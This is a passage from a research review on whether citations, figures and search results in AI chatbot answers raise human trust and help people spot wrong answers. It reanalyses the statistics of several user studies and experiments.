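A few recent experiments have added visuals to AI systems, though none tests how source figures affect trust. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of LinkQ, a system the researchers built to turn a question into a search of a large database of linked facts. One diagram on the screen shows the steps the system is going through, and another shows how the search connects the facts. The researchers tested LinkQ with 14 people who work in AI and data science, and deliberately included questions it tended to get wrong.

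The diagrams were meant to help people spot mistakes, but participants often believed wrong answers and gave the diagrams as a reason. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old, but then wondered if the sequel explained the answer. This happened even though Li and colleagues had warned everyone that LinkQ could be wrong and had put caution icons on the screen.

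The researchers suspect that the diagram of the system's steps, which participants liked best, did the most to create false confidence. Experts who studied the search diagram could also go wrong, because a search that looked sensible didn't always return the right answer. But the study had no group without diagrams, so some participants might have believed LinkQ anyway. The diagrams also showed how the system itself worked, while a MuDoC figure comes from the book.

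People can also prefer pictures that don't help them. In *Do Images Clarify?*, Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025) studied the questions a search system asks to find out what users want, such as which style of wedding dress they are looking for. The 73 participants strongly preferred questions that included images. But text-only questions led to better search results, because people described what they wanted more fully in their answers. Images did help with a different task, rewriting the original search. Siro and colleagues didn't measure trust, but their results are a reason not to treat the MuDoC students' enthusiasm for pictures as proof of a benefit.

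Where people think a picture comes from may also affect their trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that mark images as AI-generated, using social media-style claims. When the labels were in use, people believed true claims less if they came with a labelled AI image, and believed misleading claims more if they came with an unlabelled, human-made image. A figure marked as coming from the textbook might gain credibility in the same way, even beside a wrong answer, but the experiment didn't ask people to judge chatbot answers.

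### An experiment that would isolate the pictures

A better test would give people the same chatbot answers with a relevant figure, an irrelevant figure or no figure, and make half of the answers wrong. For the pulley question, for example, some people would see the right answer, 1.96 metres per second squared, and others the wrong one, 3.27. The relevant figure would be the textbook's diagram of two weights hanging over a pulley, and the irrelevant one could be a diagram of a lens from another chapter. Apart from the figure and the number, every version would have the same wording and the same link to the source page.

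The diagram of the pulley shows what the question is about but doesn't give the acceleration. Another version could use a figure that does, such as a graph of acceleration against the difference between two weights that total 5 kg. A reader could find 1 kg on the graph, read off 1.96 and reject 3.27. If the graph improved people's judgement and the diagram didn't, designers would have a reason to choose figures that contain evidence over ones that merely match the topic.

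Each participant would judge perhaps a dozen chatbot answers, half of them correct, to questions that similar people get right about half the time without help. Participants would first answer each question on their own, then rate their trust in the chatbot's answer and give a final answer, so that the researchers could measure reliance as well as trust. The researchers could also record whether participants opened the source. Because the photograph effect depends on comparison, one group should see a mixture of displays, and the other participants should see only one type.

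Suppose that without a figure, people give right answers an average trust rating of 7 out of 10 and wrong ones 5. If the relevant figure raises these ratings to 8 and 6, trust has increased by a point, but discrimination, the gap between the two ratings, is still 2. If the ratings become 8 and 4, discrimination has doubled, but average trust across all the answers hasn't changed. If the lens diagram raises trust as much as the pulley diagram, people are responding to the presence of a textbook picture rather than to what it shows.

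The experiment would need far more than 30 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations in discrimination between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

people. For a fairly small difference of 0.3, that is about 175 per group, or 525 for three groups that each see one type of display. The participants who see a mixture would come on top of that.

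## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

Two experiments from the spring of 2024 found that citations make people trust AI answers slightly more. Both also suggest that irrelevant or broken citations raise trust nearly as much as good ones, and thousands of votes on rival chatbots suggest the same. The most likely reason is that few people check where a citation leads. In the pulley example, the numeral 1 after the answer could lead to a page that derives the formula or to an unrelated page, and the student can't tell which unless she opens the page or at least looks at its address.

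### Why a numeral might raise trust

One proposed reason is social proof, the tendency to treat other people's behaviour as evidence, as when someone picks the busier of two restaurants. Ding and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots, where a citation suggests that someone besides the chatbot supports the answer. If this is why citations raise trust, five citations should raise it more than one.

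Ding and colleagues also think that people trust an answer more when they can check it, even if they never do. This follows from Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and goes home, and she may find that easier if she knows she could walk in and watch. If so, a single link should be enough to raise trust, because it lets people check. The people who do check should be the ones who trust the answer least.

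Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, offer the simpler explanation that references give an answer a "veneer of rigor", making it look well researched whether or not it is. If so, a link that leads nowhere should raise trust as much as a valid one, as long as it looks normal.

All of these explanations predict that an irrelevant citation will raise trust if nobody opens it. They differ on whether more citations would raise trust further, and on whether a citation number that people couldn't click would raise it at all.

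### Random citations on people's own questions

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated GPT-4's answers, which the software cut to at most three sentences. About a third saw no citations, a third saw one after each answer, and a third saw five.

After GPT-4 wrote an answer, the software searched Google for the answer's text and cited the top result or the top five. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it replaced these pages with ones it had found for other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might have cited a page about taxes. Ding and colleagues call the original pages "valid", but they don't report checking whether those pages supported the answers. The experiment therefore compares pages that were probably on topic with pages that probably weren't.

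Answers with no citation averaged 7.73 out of 10, answers with one averaged 8.10, and answers with five averaged 8.17. Both cited groups scored significantly higher than the uncited group, but the difference between one citation and five could easily be due to chance. The cited answers also took slightly longer to appear because the software had to search for the pages, and that delay might have affected the ratings a little.

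People rated answers to factual questions 0.37 points higher than answers to other questions, so the type of question made about as much difference as whether the answer had a citation.

### Does the headline about random citations hold up?

According to the study's abstract, citations raised trust "even when the citations were random". The main evidence is a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding others constant, in this case age, education, politics and other personal characteristics. Having citations added 0.394 points, and random citations took off 0.268. The estimated effect of random citations, compared with none, is therefore

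0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126 points.

The regression shows that 0.394 and −0.268 each differ significantly from zero. It doesn't test whether their sum does. A rough standard error for the sum comes from the spread of the ratings, about 2.3 points, and the number of answers in each group, about 870 with random citations and 1,064 with none:

2.3 × √(1/870 + 1/1,064) ≈ 0.105.

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.08 to +0.33, so random citations might have had no effect at all.

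The unadjusted averages support the headline claim more strongly. Cited answers averaged 8.14 overall. If random citations scored 0.268 below valid ones, they averaged about 7.99, which is 0.26 above uncited answers. The difference between 0.126 and 0.26 may come from the adjustment for personal characteristics, or from how the researchers coded people who saw no citations.

Even 0.26 is uncertain, because each person gave ten ratings and a generous person tends to give ten high ones. The regression treated the ratings as if they came from unrelated people, which makes its results look more precise than they are. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of r, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

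√(1 + 9r).

Ding and colleagues don't report r. If it were 0.3, the standard errors would nearly double. The gain from having citations would still be significant, but only barely. The loss from random citations would no longer be significant, and neither estimate comparing random citations with none would be distinguishable from zero.

Much of the 0.268-point loss with random citations may reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. Participants saw a citation's address only if they held the mouse over its numeral, which they did for about one answer in ten. To lower the average for all answers by that much, irrelevant addresses would have had to lower the ratings of inspected answers by about 2.7 points. But inspected answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Seeing an irrelevant address might also have lowered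 trust in later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and found none.

The design of the display provides a better argument for the headline. A random citation looks exactly like a valid one until someone inspects it, so if uninspected citations raise trust, uninspected random ones must too. But this supports a narrower claim than the headline, that an irrelevant citation can raise people's trust in an answer when they haven't looked at the citation. It doesn't show that they would still trust the answer more after seeing that the citation is irrelevant.

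Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between answers whose random citations people had inspected, which scored 7.55, and answers with no citations, which scored 7.73 (p = 0.38). An irrelevant citation may therefore stop raising trust once someone looks at it. But people probably inspected answers they already doubted, so those answers might have scored low with any citation.

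### Did checking lower trust?

Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. A check only required hovering over a citation, so some of the 193 may have been accidental. Among people who saw five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 among people who saw one. Five citations offer more to be curious about, but they are also easier to hover over by accident.

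In Ding and colleagues' study, people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The regression predicts checking from trust, with each extra point of trust associated with 0.058 fewer checks, and their theory also treats doubt as the cause of checking. They describe the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which sounds as though checking caused the decrease.

We can't tell from the data whether checking a citation lowers trust or low trust leads people to check. A student who doubts the figure 1.96 might look at the citation because of her doubt. Another student might look first, see an address that has nothing to do with physics, and lower her rating. A third might care so much about the question that she both checks more and rates more strictly. To separate these cases, researchers would have to record trust before and after a check, or randomly ask some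 people to check.

Looking at an irrelevant address didn't seem to lower people's trust much. Their ratings of later answers didn't fall significantly, and people with random citations made fewer checks than people with valid ones. Perhaps they saw one irrelevant address and decided that the citations weren't worth looking at, without deciding the same about the answers.

### The same Google answers with and without references

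Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched those of US adults. They used the text of real AI Overviews for nine searches. Five searches were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change.

The wording was the same in every version. One group of 814 people saw the text alone, and another of 785 saw it with clickable references. Other groups saw it with coloured highlighting, with the share of users who had supposedly found it helpful, or with an explanation of how AI search works. Another group saw it as an ordinary search result and read that AI had not written it.

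Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on scales from 1 to 7. Li and Aral reversed the bias ratings and averaged all five into a score that is closer to perceived credibility than to trust. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121 points on a seven-point scale. These effects are small, but the evidence for them is better than in Ding and colleagues' study. Li and Aral registered their analysis plan in advance and checked whether the results held after accounting for repeated ratings. They reshuffled the assignment of people to groups 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. This happened in 3.0% of the reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Both figures are below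 the usual 5% threshold, but closer to it than the original standard errors suggested.

The same test weakened another finding, that people trust AI search less than traditional search. People gave the ordinary search result slightly higher trust scores than the AI answer, by 0.043 points, but a difference that large appeared in 27% of the reshuffles, so the trust scores provide little support for the claim. People were also more willing to share the ordinary search result, and the test did support that difference.

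Li and Aral also checked whether the groups were comparable. More people dropped out of the reference group (4.2%, compared with 2.6% overall), but the difference was just short of significant, and participants' background characteristics didn't predict who left. The groups differed significantly on only 4 of 51 characteristics, about as many as expected by chance. In a placebo test, the software assigned answers to two versions that were actually identical, and the ratings did not differ.

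### What one bad link can show

For seven of the nine searches, Li and Aral prepared a second version of the reference group's answer with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the group saw the faulty version for three of the seven searches, chosen at random.

The bad link changed trust by −0.021 points, with a standard error of 0.014. The 95% confidence interval is

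−0.021 ± 1.96 × 0.014, or about −0.05 to +0.01.

Since references had added 0.091 points, one bad link probably cost no more than about half of that gain, and possibly nothing.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". Their experiment supports this only for an answer in which one link was bad and the others could still reassure the reader. The result might differ if every link failed, as can happen when a model makes up its references.

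The evidence on irrelevant pages is even weaker. A broken link shows a problem with the link, but an irrelevant page may mean that the answer has no support. For the two searches with irrelevant pages, the estimated effect was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.066. The interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant page might have eliminated the whole benefit of references or added to it.

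Probably few people noticed the bad link. The reference group made 0.33 more clicks per page and stayed about six seconds longer than people who saw no references. Even if every extra click was on a reference, that is about one for every three answers. People clicked most on the first page they saw, so Li and Aral tested whether a bad link there reduced their trust. They found no significant effect on trust in that answer or in the others.

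### References beside answers that were already wrong

Li and Aral left two searches out of the bad-link test because Google's own answers were already faulty. The answer on vaccines listed a booster every ten years as recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. The answer on government policies to fight inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

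Participants rated two faulty answers, one about inflation and one about vaccines, which provided an unplanned test of how references affect trust in a wrong answer. References significantly raised trust in the inflation answer but had no significant effect on trust in the vaccine answer. Two answers are too few for a general conclusion, but the inflation result shows that references can raise trust in a faulty answer.

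In the other seven searches, references significantly raised trust only for the answers on AI and jobs and on civilian oversight of the police. They made no significant difference for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare or climate change. A further test suggested that the effect does vary by topic. One possible reason is that people with firm views on gun control or immigration judge an answer by whether it agrees with them, so references have little effect.

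### Who responded most to references

References raised trust more among people without a college degree, people who had never worked in technology, and Democrats. How often someone used AI made no significant difference. Li and Aral describe the groups whose trust rose more as vulnerable to the appearance of rigor.

College graduates, technology workers and Republicans trusted AI answers more than other people did, so the groups that responded most to references were the ones that had been more sceptical. Another possible explanation is that their trust had further to rise. If so, references partly closed a gap in trust between the groups. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether the sceptics had been right to doubt the answers, and Li and Aral didn't measure how accurate the answers were for most of the nine.

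### A warning that people could see

The coloured highlighting had a larger effect than the references. Li and Aral used green to highlight statements that had a valid reference, and orange for claims that conflicted with evidence they had found online. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant.

Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Answers highlighted only in orange scored 0.338 points lower than those highlighted in both colours. If people saw both versions about equally often, the orange-only version lowered trust by about 0.33 points compared with plain text, and the two-colour version hardly changed it.

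This calculation doesn't fit the claim in the study's abstract that highlighting makes people less trusting "whether that confidence is high or low". No group saw only green highlighting, which signals high confidence, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. The drop in trust seems to come from the orange warnings, and it may have been justified, since the orange text marked claims that other sources disputed.

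People who ignored a bad link did respond to a warning about missing or conflicting evidence when it was part of the answer, possibly because they could see the orange highlighting without clicking. But the highlighting was also harder to miss and often covered a whole statement, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of making a problem visible without a click.

### Votes between two cited answers

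In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied people using AI search for their own purposes. On the Search Arena website, a user asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed AI models side by side, and can vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the users' requests were simple factual questions.

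To find out which features go with winning, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many rankings of chess players. The chance that answer A beats answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βx)),

where a and b are the general strengths of the two AI models, x is the difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is how strongly that feature goes with winning. The researchers put the features on a common scale. If two AI models are equally strong and one answer is a full unit ahead on a feature with a β of 0.2, it should win about 55% of the time.

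Answers with more citations tended to win (β = 0.209), as did longer answers (β = 0.334). Longer answers have room for more citations, so length might explain part of the link between citations and winning. But Arena, which runs the site, had earlier analyzed about 7,000 votes and found that length and the number of citations both still mattered when it included them together.

Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the answers. They downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each claim-citation pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones, which correspond to win rates of about 57.1% and 56.8% between two equally strong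 models.

Miroyan and colleagues plot the coefficient for contradicting citations without giving its value, and report that it wasn't significant. This could mean that citations stop helping when the cited page contradicts the claim, or that the sample contained too few contradictions to measure their effect.

In a conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources", but their data don't fully support this. The result on irrelevant citations comes from 800 conversations, a small part of the full collection, and depends on labels assigned by a language model, Gemini, though human experts checked some of them. Gemini had only three labels to choose from, so it may have labelled some pages "irrelevant" that were on the right topic but didn't back the exact claim. Users could still have found those pages useful.

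The votes also don't show that citations caused people to prefer an answer. An answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of both kinds, and people may have voted for the extra information. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for one AI model being better than another in general, but not for a model writing an unusually good answer to a particular question. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, although they write in the abstract that preferences are "influenced by" the number of citations.

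A vote doesn't measure trust either, because someone might pick an answer that covers more of the question or has links useful for further reading. King, Miroyan and Wu, in a post on the site, suggest that references make an answer feel credible even if users don't click them. That fits the two experiments, but the post includes no data on clicks or credibility.

Some users seem to have cared what the sources were. Answers that cited technology sites, blogs and forums, or social media were somewhat more likely to win, and answers that cited Wikipedia were somewhat less likely to. The researchers read some of the losing answers and noticed that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question. Users may have been reacting to this weakness in the answer without looking at the source.

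### How large are the effects?

The three studies used different scales, but their results can be roughly converted to the chance that a randomly chosen rating of an answer with citations is higher than a randomly chosen rating of an answer without them. Leaving ties aside, this chance would be 50% if citations had no effect. For Search Arena, the equivalent is the chance that the answer with more citations wins the vote.

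| Study | Comparison | Reported difference | Chance that the answer with more citations comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | One or five citations against none | About 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10 | About 55% |
| Li and Aral | References against none | 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 7 | About 52% |
| Miroyan and colleagues | One unit more citations on the common scale | Coefficient of 0.209 | About 55% |

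The effects are small, and the best-controlled experiment found the smallest. Li and Aral's participants rated answers to questions the researchers chose, many on topics where people already have opinions, while Ding and colleagues' participants asked about whatever they liked and may have known less about the answers. Ding and colleagues' study also had few participants, so chance could also account for some of the difference between the two studies' results.

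Together, the studies make it likely that citations slightly raise trust among people who haven't checked them, even when the citations don't support the answer. The studies don't show that people keep this added trust after finding out that a citation is irrelevant. Most participants in both experiments probably never found out.

### Which explanation fits best?

Five citations did not raise trust more than one, although Ding and colleagues had expected them to, as social proof predicts. This result better fits the explanation that citations raise trust by giving users the option to check, since one link already provides that option. In Search Arena, though, answers with more citations won more often. Users there could compare answers directly, as in the MuDoC study, so a difference in the number of citations was easier to notice.

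Li and Aral's experiment included a more direct test of social proof. Some answers came with a line giving the share of users who had found the information helpful, which was either high (65% to 95%) or low (5% to 35%). Trust was 0.213 points lower with the low figures than with the high ones. If people saw both about equally often, the high figures raised trust by roughly 0.12 points over plain text, slightly more than references did. Social proof can therefore produce an effect about as large as that of references, but this doesn't show that people read a citation as an endorsement.

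One bad link may have made so little difference because citations make an answer look rigorous, or because few people clicked. That look of rigour could also explain why people without a degree responded more strongly, since they may have less practice in judging references, but their lower starting point explains this equally well.

Neither experiment included citation numerals that people can't click. That version would help to show whether citations raise trust because people have the option to check them or because they make an answer look rigorous. Unclickable numerals should raise trust about as much as real links if the look of rigour matters, but have little effect if the option to check is what matters.

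## Do people check the sources, and does checking help?

In everyday use, people rarely open the sources an AI answer cites. They check more often in experiments where their task is to judge answers, and checking helps most when the pages they find agree on the right answer.

### How often people open a cited source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) has the best count of source clicks. It uses web browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. On pages with an overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without an overview.

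The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, which makes the figure too low. But when a page appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, they counted a click on it as a click on the overview, which inflates it. They collected the overviews by repeating the searches in April, when Google may have cited different pages.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found fewer clicks on ordinary results when an overview was present, even after allowing for each person's habits, the length of the search and whether it was a question. Length and question form matter because Google shows overviews more often for long searches and for questions, and people might click less on such searches anyway.

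A field experiment from early 2026 provides stronger evidence that overviews keep people from visiting other sites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 people installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed the overviews for 374 of them, 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's conversational AI Mode. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews were removed. The reduction came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks on ordinary results and cited sources together, so we can't tell how many of the 0.38 clicks per search went to the sources.

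The company SparkToro estimated that as much as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This much-quoted figure is even less informative about how often people check sources, because it includes searches that had no AI answer to check.

People describe themselves as much more careful than the browsing data suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they did some of the time.

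Both results could be accurate, because the survey asked about people's habits and the browsing data count clicks per visit. Pew's panel made 12,593 searches that produced an overview, or about 24 for each person who saw any. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a source click, the share of people who clicked at least once in the month would be

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%.

The true share would be lower if a few people made most of the clicks. The rest of the gap may come from people exaggerating how often they check, differences between chatbots and search, and checks that don't involve clicking a citation.

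### Checking without a click, and clicking without a check

The pulley student could verify her answer without clicking a citation by applying Newton's laws, running her own search, or reading a passage that the chatbot displays beside the answer. Looking up more information online was among the most common methods in the survey by Warren and colleagues.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which pages 199 people opened while they answered questions with a chatbot's help. About two thirds of them opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of these pages, so counting citation clicks would have missed nearly all of the checking.

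Clicking on a source doesn't always mean checking the answer, either. Someone might open a page out of interest in the subject, or give up on a long page before reaching the relevant passage. Even a careful reader can get the wrong answer if the page is inconsistent, like the Wikipedia page that gave two opening years for Bob Marley's museum.

### When is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. In a simple version of this idea, p is how likely the student thinks it is that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the cost of using a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

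p × d × L > c.

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong. A wrong answer would cost her 20 minutes of corrections later, and a check against the textbook would catch nine errors out of ten. The check is then worth

0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 minutes

of her time. If one click takes her to the highlighted formula, she can put in the two masses in about a minute, so she checks. If the link opens a 40-page chapter and she needs six minutes to find the formula, she doesn't. She would search the chapter only if she thought the answer had at least a one in three chance of being wrong. For the highlighted passage, a chance of about 6% would be enough.

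Whether she checks also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer would lose her 100 minutes, the check would be worth spending up to nine minutes on, so she would search the chapter too.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw the AI's route to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could catch the mistake.

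In the first study, the highlighted route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50. This broadly fits the account, because a small maze is about as easy to solve as to check, while a highlighted route saves a lot of work on a large one. However, the researchers had also expected the route to help on the 25 by 25 mazes.

Later studies varied how hard the route was to check, for example by replacing the highlighting with written directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance fell more when the route was easier to check. It also fell when people earned more money for a correct answer.

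These results may not fully apply to citations. A highlighted route puts everything a person needs to check it on the screen, and a wrong route always crosses a wall, while a bad citation often has no such obvious error. The researchers also tried to keep trust from affecting the results, whereas a citation can make checking easier and raise trust at the same time.

### A chatbot and a search engine side by side

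Yazan and colleagues tested whether people still rely on a chatbot's wrong answers when a search engine is one click away. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed each person three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened Google results for the question, and people could also use any other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

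Participants still relied on the chatbot. Their odds of answering a question correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. People were no more likely to open such pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

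People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open these pages. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an existing attitude that affects whether people check, but they measured it after the task, so low trust may be partly a result of checking, as it may have been in the study by Ding and colleagues.

The design may also have made individual habits look more important than they usually are. All six questions were difficult trivia with the same small bonus, so participants had little reason to check one answer more carefully than another. The researchers also gave the right and wrong answers a similar structure and made sure all the links worked, which left few visible signs of an error. In everyday life the stakes vary, and 39% of the people Warren and colleagues surveyed said they double-check when a subject is important.

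Opening more web pages wasn't associated with better accuracy. This too may be due to the choice of questions, because the researchers picked ones on which online sources conflict. The chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a participant who searched could easily have found support for it. For the biodiversity question, the right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which a Wikipedia page also ranks above Colombia.

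People who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check answers. But the same person did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual. The advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than from the extra check.

### Did a friendlier chatbot mislead people?

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a warm version of the chatbot. It gave the same answers as the neutral one, but added emojis and emotional words, started with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it made people more likely to agree with wrong answers (p = 0.030). The researchers' model implies that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer about 53% of the time from the warm chatbot and 35% of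 the time from the neutral one.

Warmth raised agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones (estimates of 0.66 and 0.72 on the log-odds scale). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but it narrowly missed significance for right ones (p = 0.057). The effect may not be real, because it was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077). If it is real, warmth probably makes people agree more with whatever the chatbot tells them, much as the photographs of celebrities made people answer "true" more often.

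### Search results beside true and false answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, studied what happens when people don't have to decide whether to look for evidence. Each of their 560 US participants rated nine AI answers, three true, three with a minor error and three with a major one. For example, the true answer to what happens if you swallow gum was that it generally passes through the digestive system. The version with a minor error added that gum often blocks the intestines, and the version with a major error claimed that it can wrap around your organs and tickle you into uncontrollable laughter.

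A control group of 191 people saw only the answers. Another 192 also saw fixed screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The remaining 177 ran a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in, and uploaded a screenshot of what they found. Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Group | True answers | Minor errors | Major errors | Gap between true answers and minor errors |
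|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers by similar amounts. Only people who searched for themselves rated true answers higher than the control group did, and that difference was small (p = 0.036). Either kind of search roughly doubled the gap in ratings between true answers and those with minor errors, a measure of how well people told them apart. People who saw search results still rated the answers with minor errors above the scale's midpoint of 3.

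It isn't clear why the fixed results didn't raise the ratings of true answers. The two groups' search results were about equally relevant and correct. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI system seems to be confirming its own answer. People may also read results more carefully when they run the search themselves. People who ran their own searches were also more confident in their ratings of true answers (4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.91 in the control group).

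In both groups, about 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer. This probably explains much of why searching helped here but not in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where the sources conflicted.

People who saw search results also rated the AI model lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the control group. The lower rating seems justified, since two thirds of the answers were false. Showing people evidence might lower the ratings of a more accurate chatbot by less, or even raise them.

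### Does easier checking lead to more checking?

Nahar and colleagues' results show that checking can help, but not whether people will check when they have a choice. The maze studies come closer to answering that, because following the highlighted route was optional. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was easier to follow, which suggests that they checked more, but the researchers didn't measure whether people examined the route.

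Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who described the effort of checking as a barrier. One said that if she were in a rush, she probably wouldn't want to do the "extra work". The interviewees preferred designs that showed excerpts from the source, partly because excerpts would make checking less work. But they were reacting to pictures of possible designs, and might not read the excerpts in practice.

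Showing people more detailed evidence doesn't necessarily make checking easier. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that compares the claims in an AI answer with the claims and evidence in research papers. In a study with 26 researchers, the system lowered their trust in the AI's text compared with ordinary citations, but they edited the text about as much. Time pressure, slow responses and a complicated screen kept them from making much use of the evidence.

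Being able to check sources may also raise trust by itself. Ding and colleagues' study, in which people rarely inspected the citations, and comments from MuDoC's users both suggest this. Neither study shows that making sources easier to reach led to more checking.

To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary only the effort of reaching the same passage, and record both trust and checks. None of these studies did that. Both effects could also occur together and work against each other. Suppose the one-click link itself reassures the pulley student, so that she now sees a 5% chance of error instead of 10%. The check would then be worth

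0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 minutes,

which is less than the minute it takes. She would skip it, even though the link had made checking six times as fast.

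## Which ways of showing sources help people pick the better answer?

In the experiments so far, links to accurate pages and plain notices that an answer has no source did the most to help people pick better answers, while general disclaimers did little. A display should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so it fails if it raises or lowers trust in both alike. Most of these experiments measured reliance by comparing how often people adopted right answers with how often they adopted wrong ones.

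### Labelling answers that have no source

In Łajewska and Balog's study, people compared a better answer with a weaker one, before and after seeing an explanation. For ten questions, the explanation listed the passages behind the better answer, and for another ten, it linked each statement to its passage. The weaker answers to these 20 questions came from the model's memory and carried a notice saying so. For the last ten, a note on coverage listed points the weaker answer might have missed.

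Participants rated which of two answers they trusted more on a five-point scale. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before the explanations and in 165 afterwards. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 69 comparisons: 27 with statement-level links, 23 with source lists and 19 with coverage notes. The rest of the gain must have come from people who at first favoured neither answer.

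Each type of explanation appeared in 100 comparisons, so the differences between 27, 23 and 19 could easily be due to chance. The questions also differed. Those with links were often factual, such as comparing Ponzi schemes with similar frauds, while many with coverage notes were matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

Only 21 crowd workers took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The study had no group that rated the same pair twice without an explanation, so some people may have changed their minds just because the researchers asked again.

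The notices on the weaker answers came close to telling readers which answer was worse. Someone who reads that one answer "has no traceable origin" and sees a list of passages with the other can pick the better one without judging any evidence. Designers could use such a notice, because software can record whether it retrieved anything before the model wrote its answer. The study didn't test the harder case, in which both answers have citations but only one answer's citations support it.

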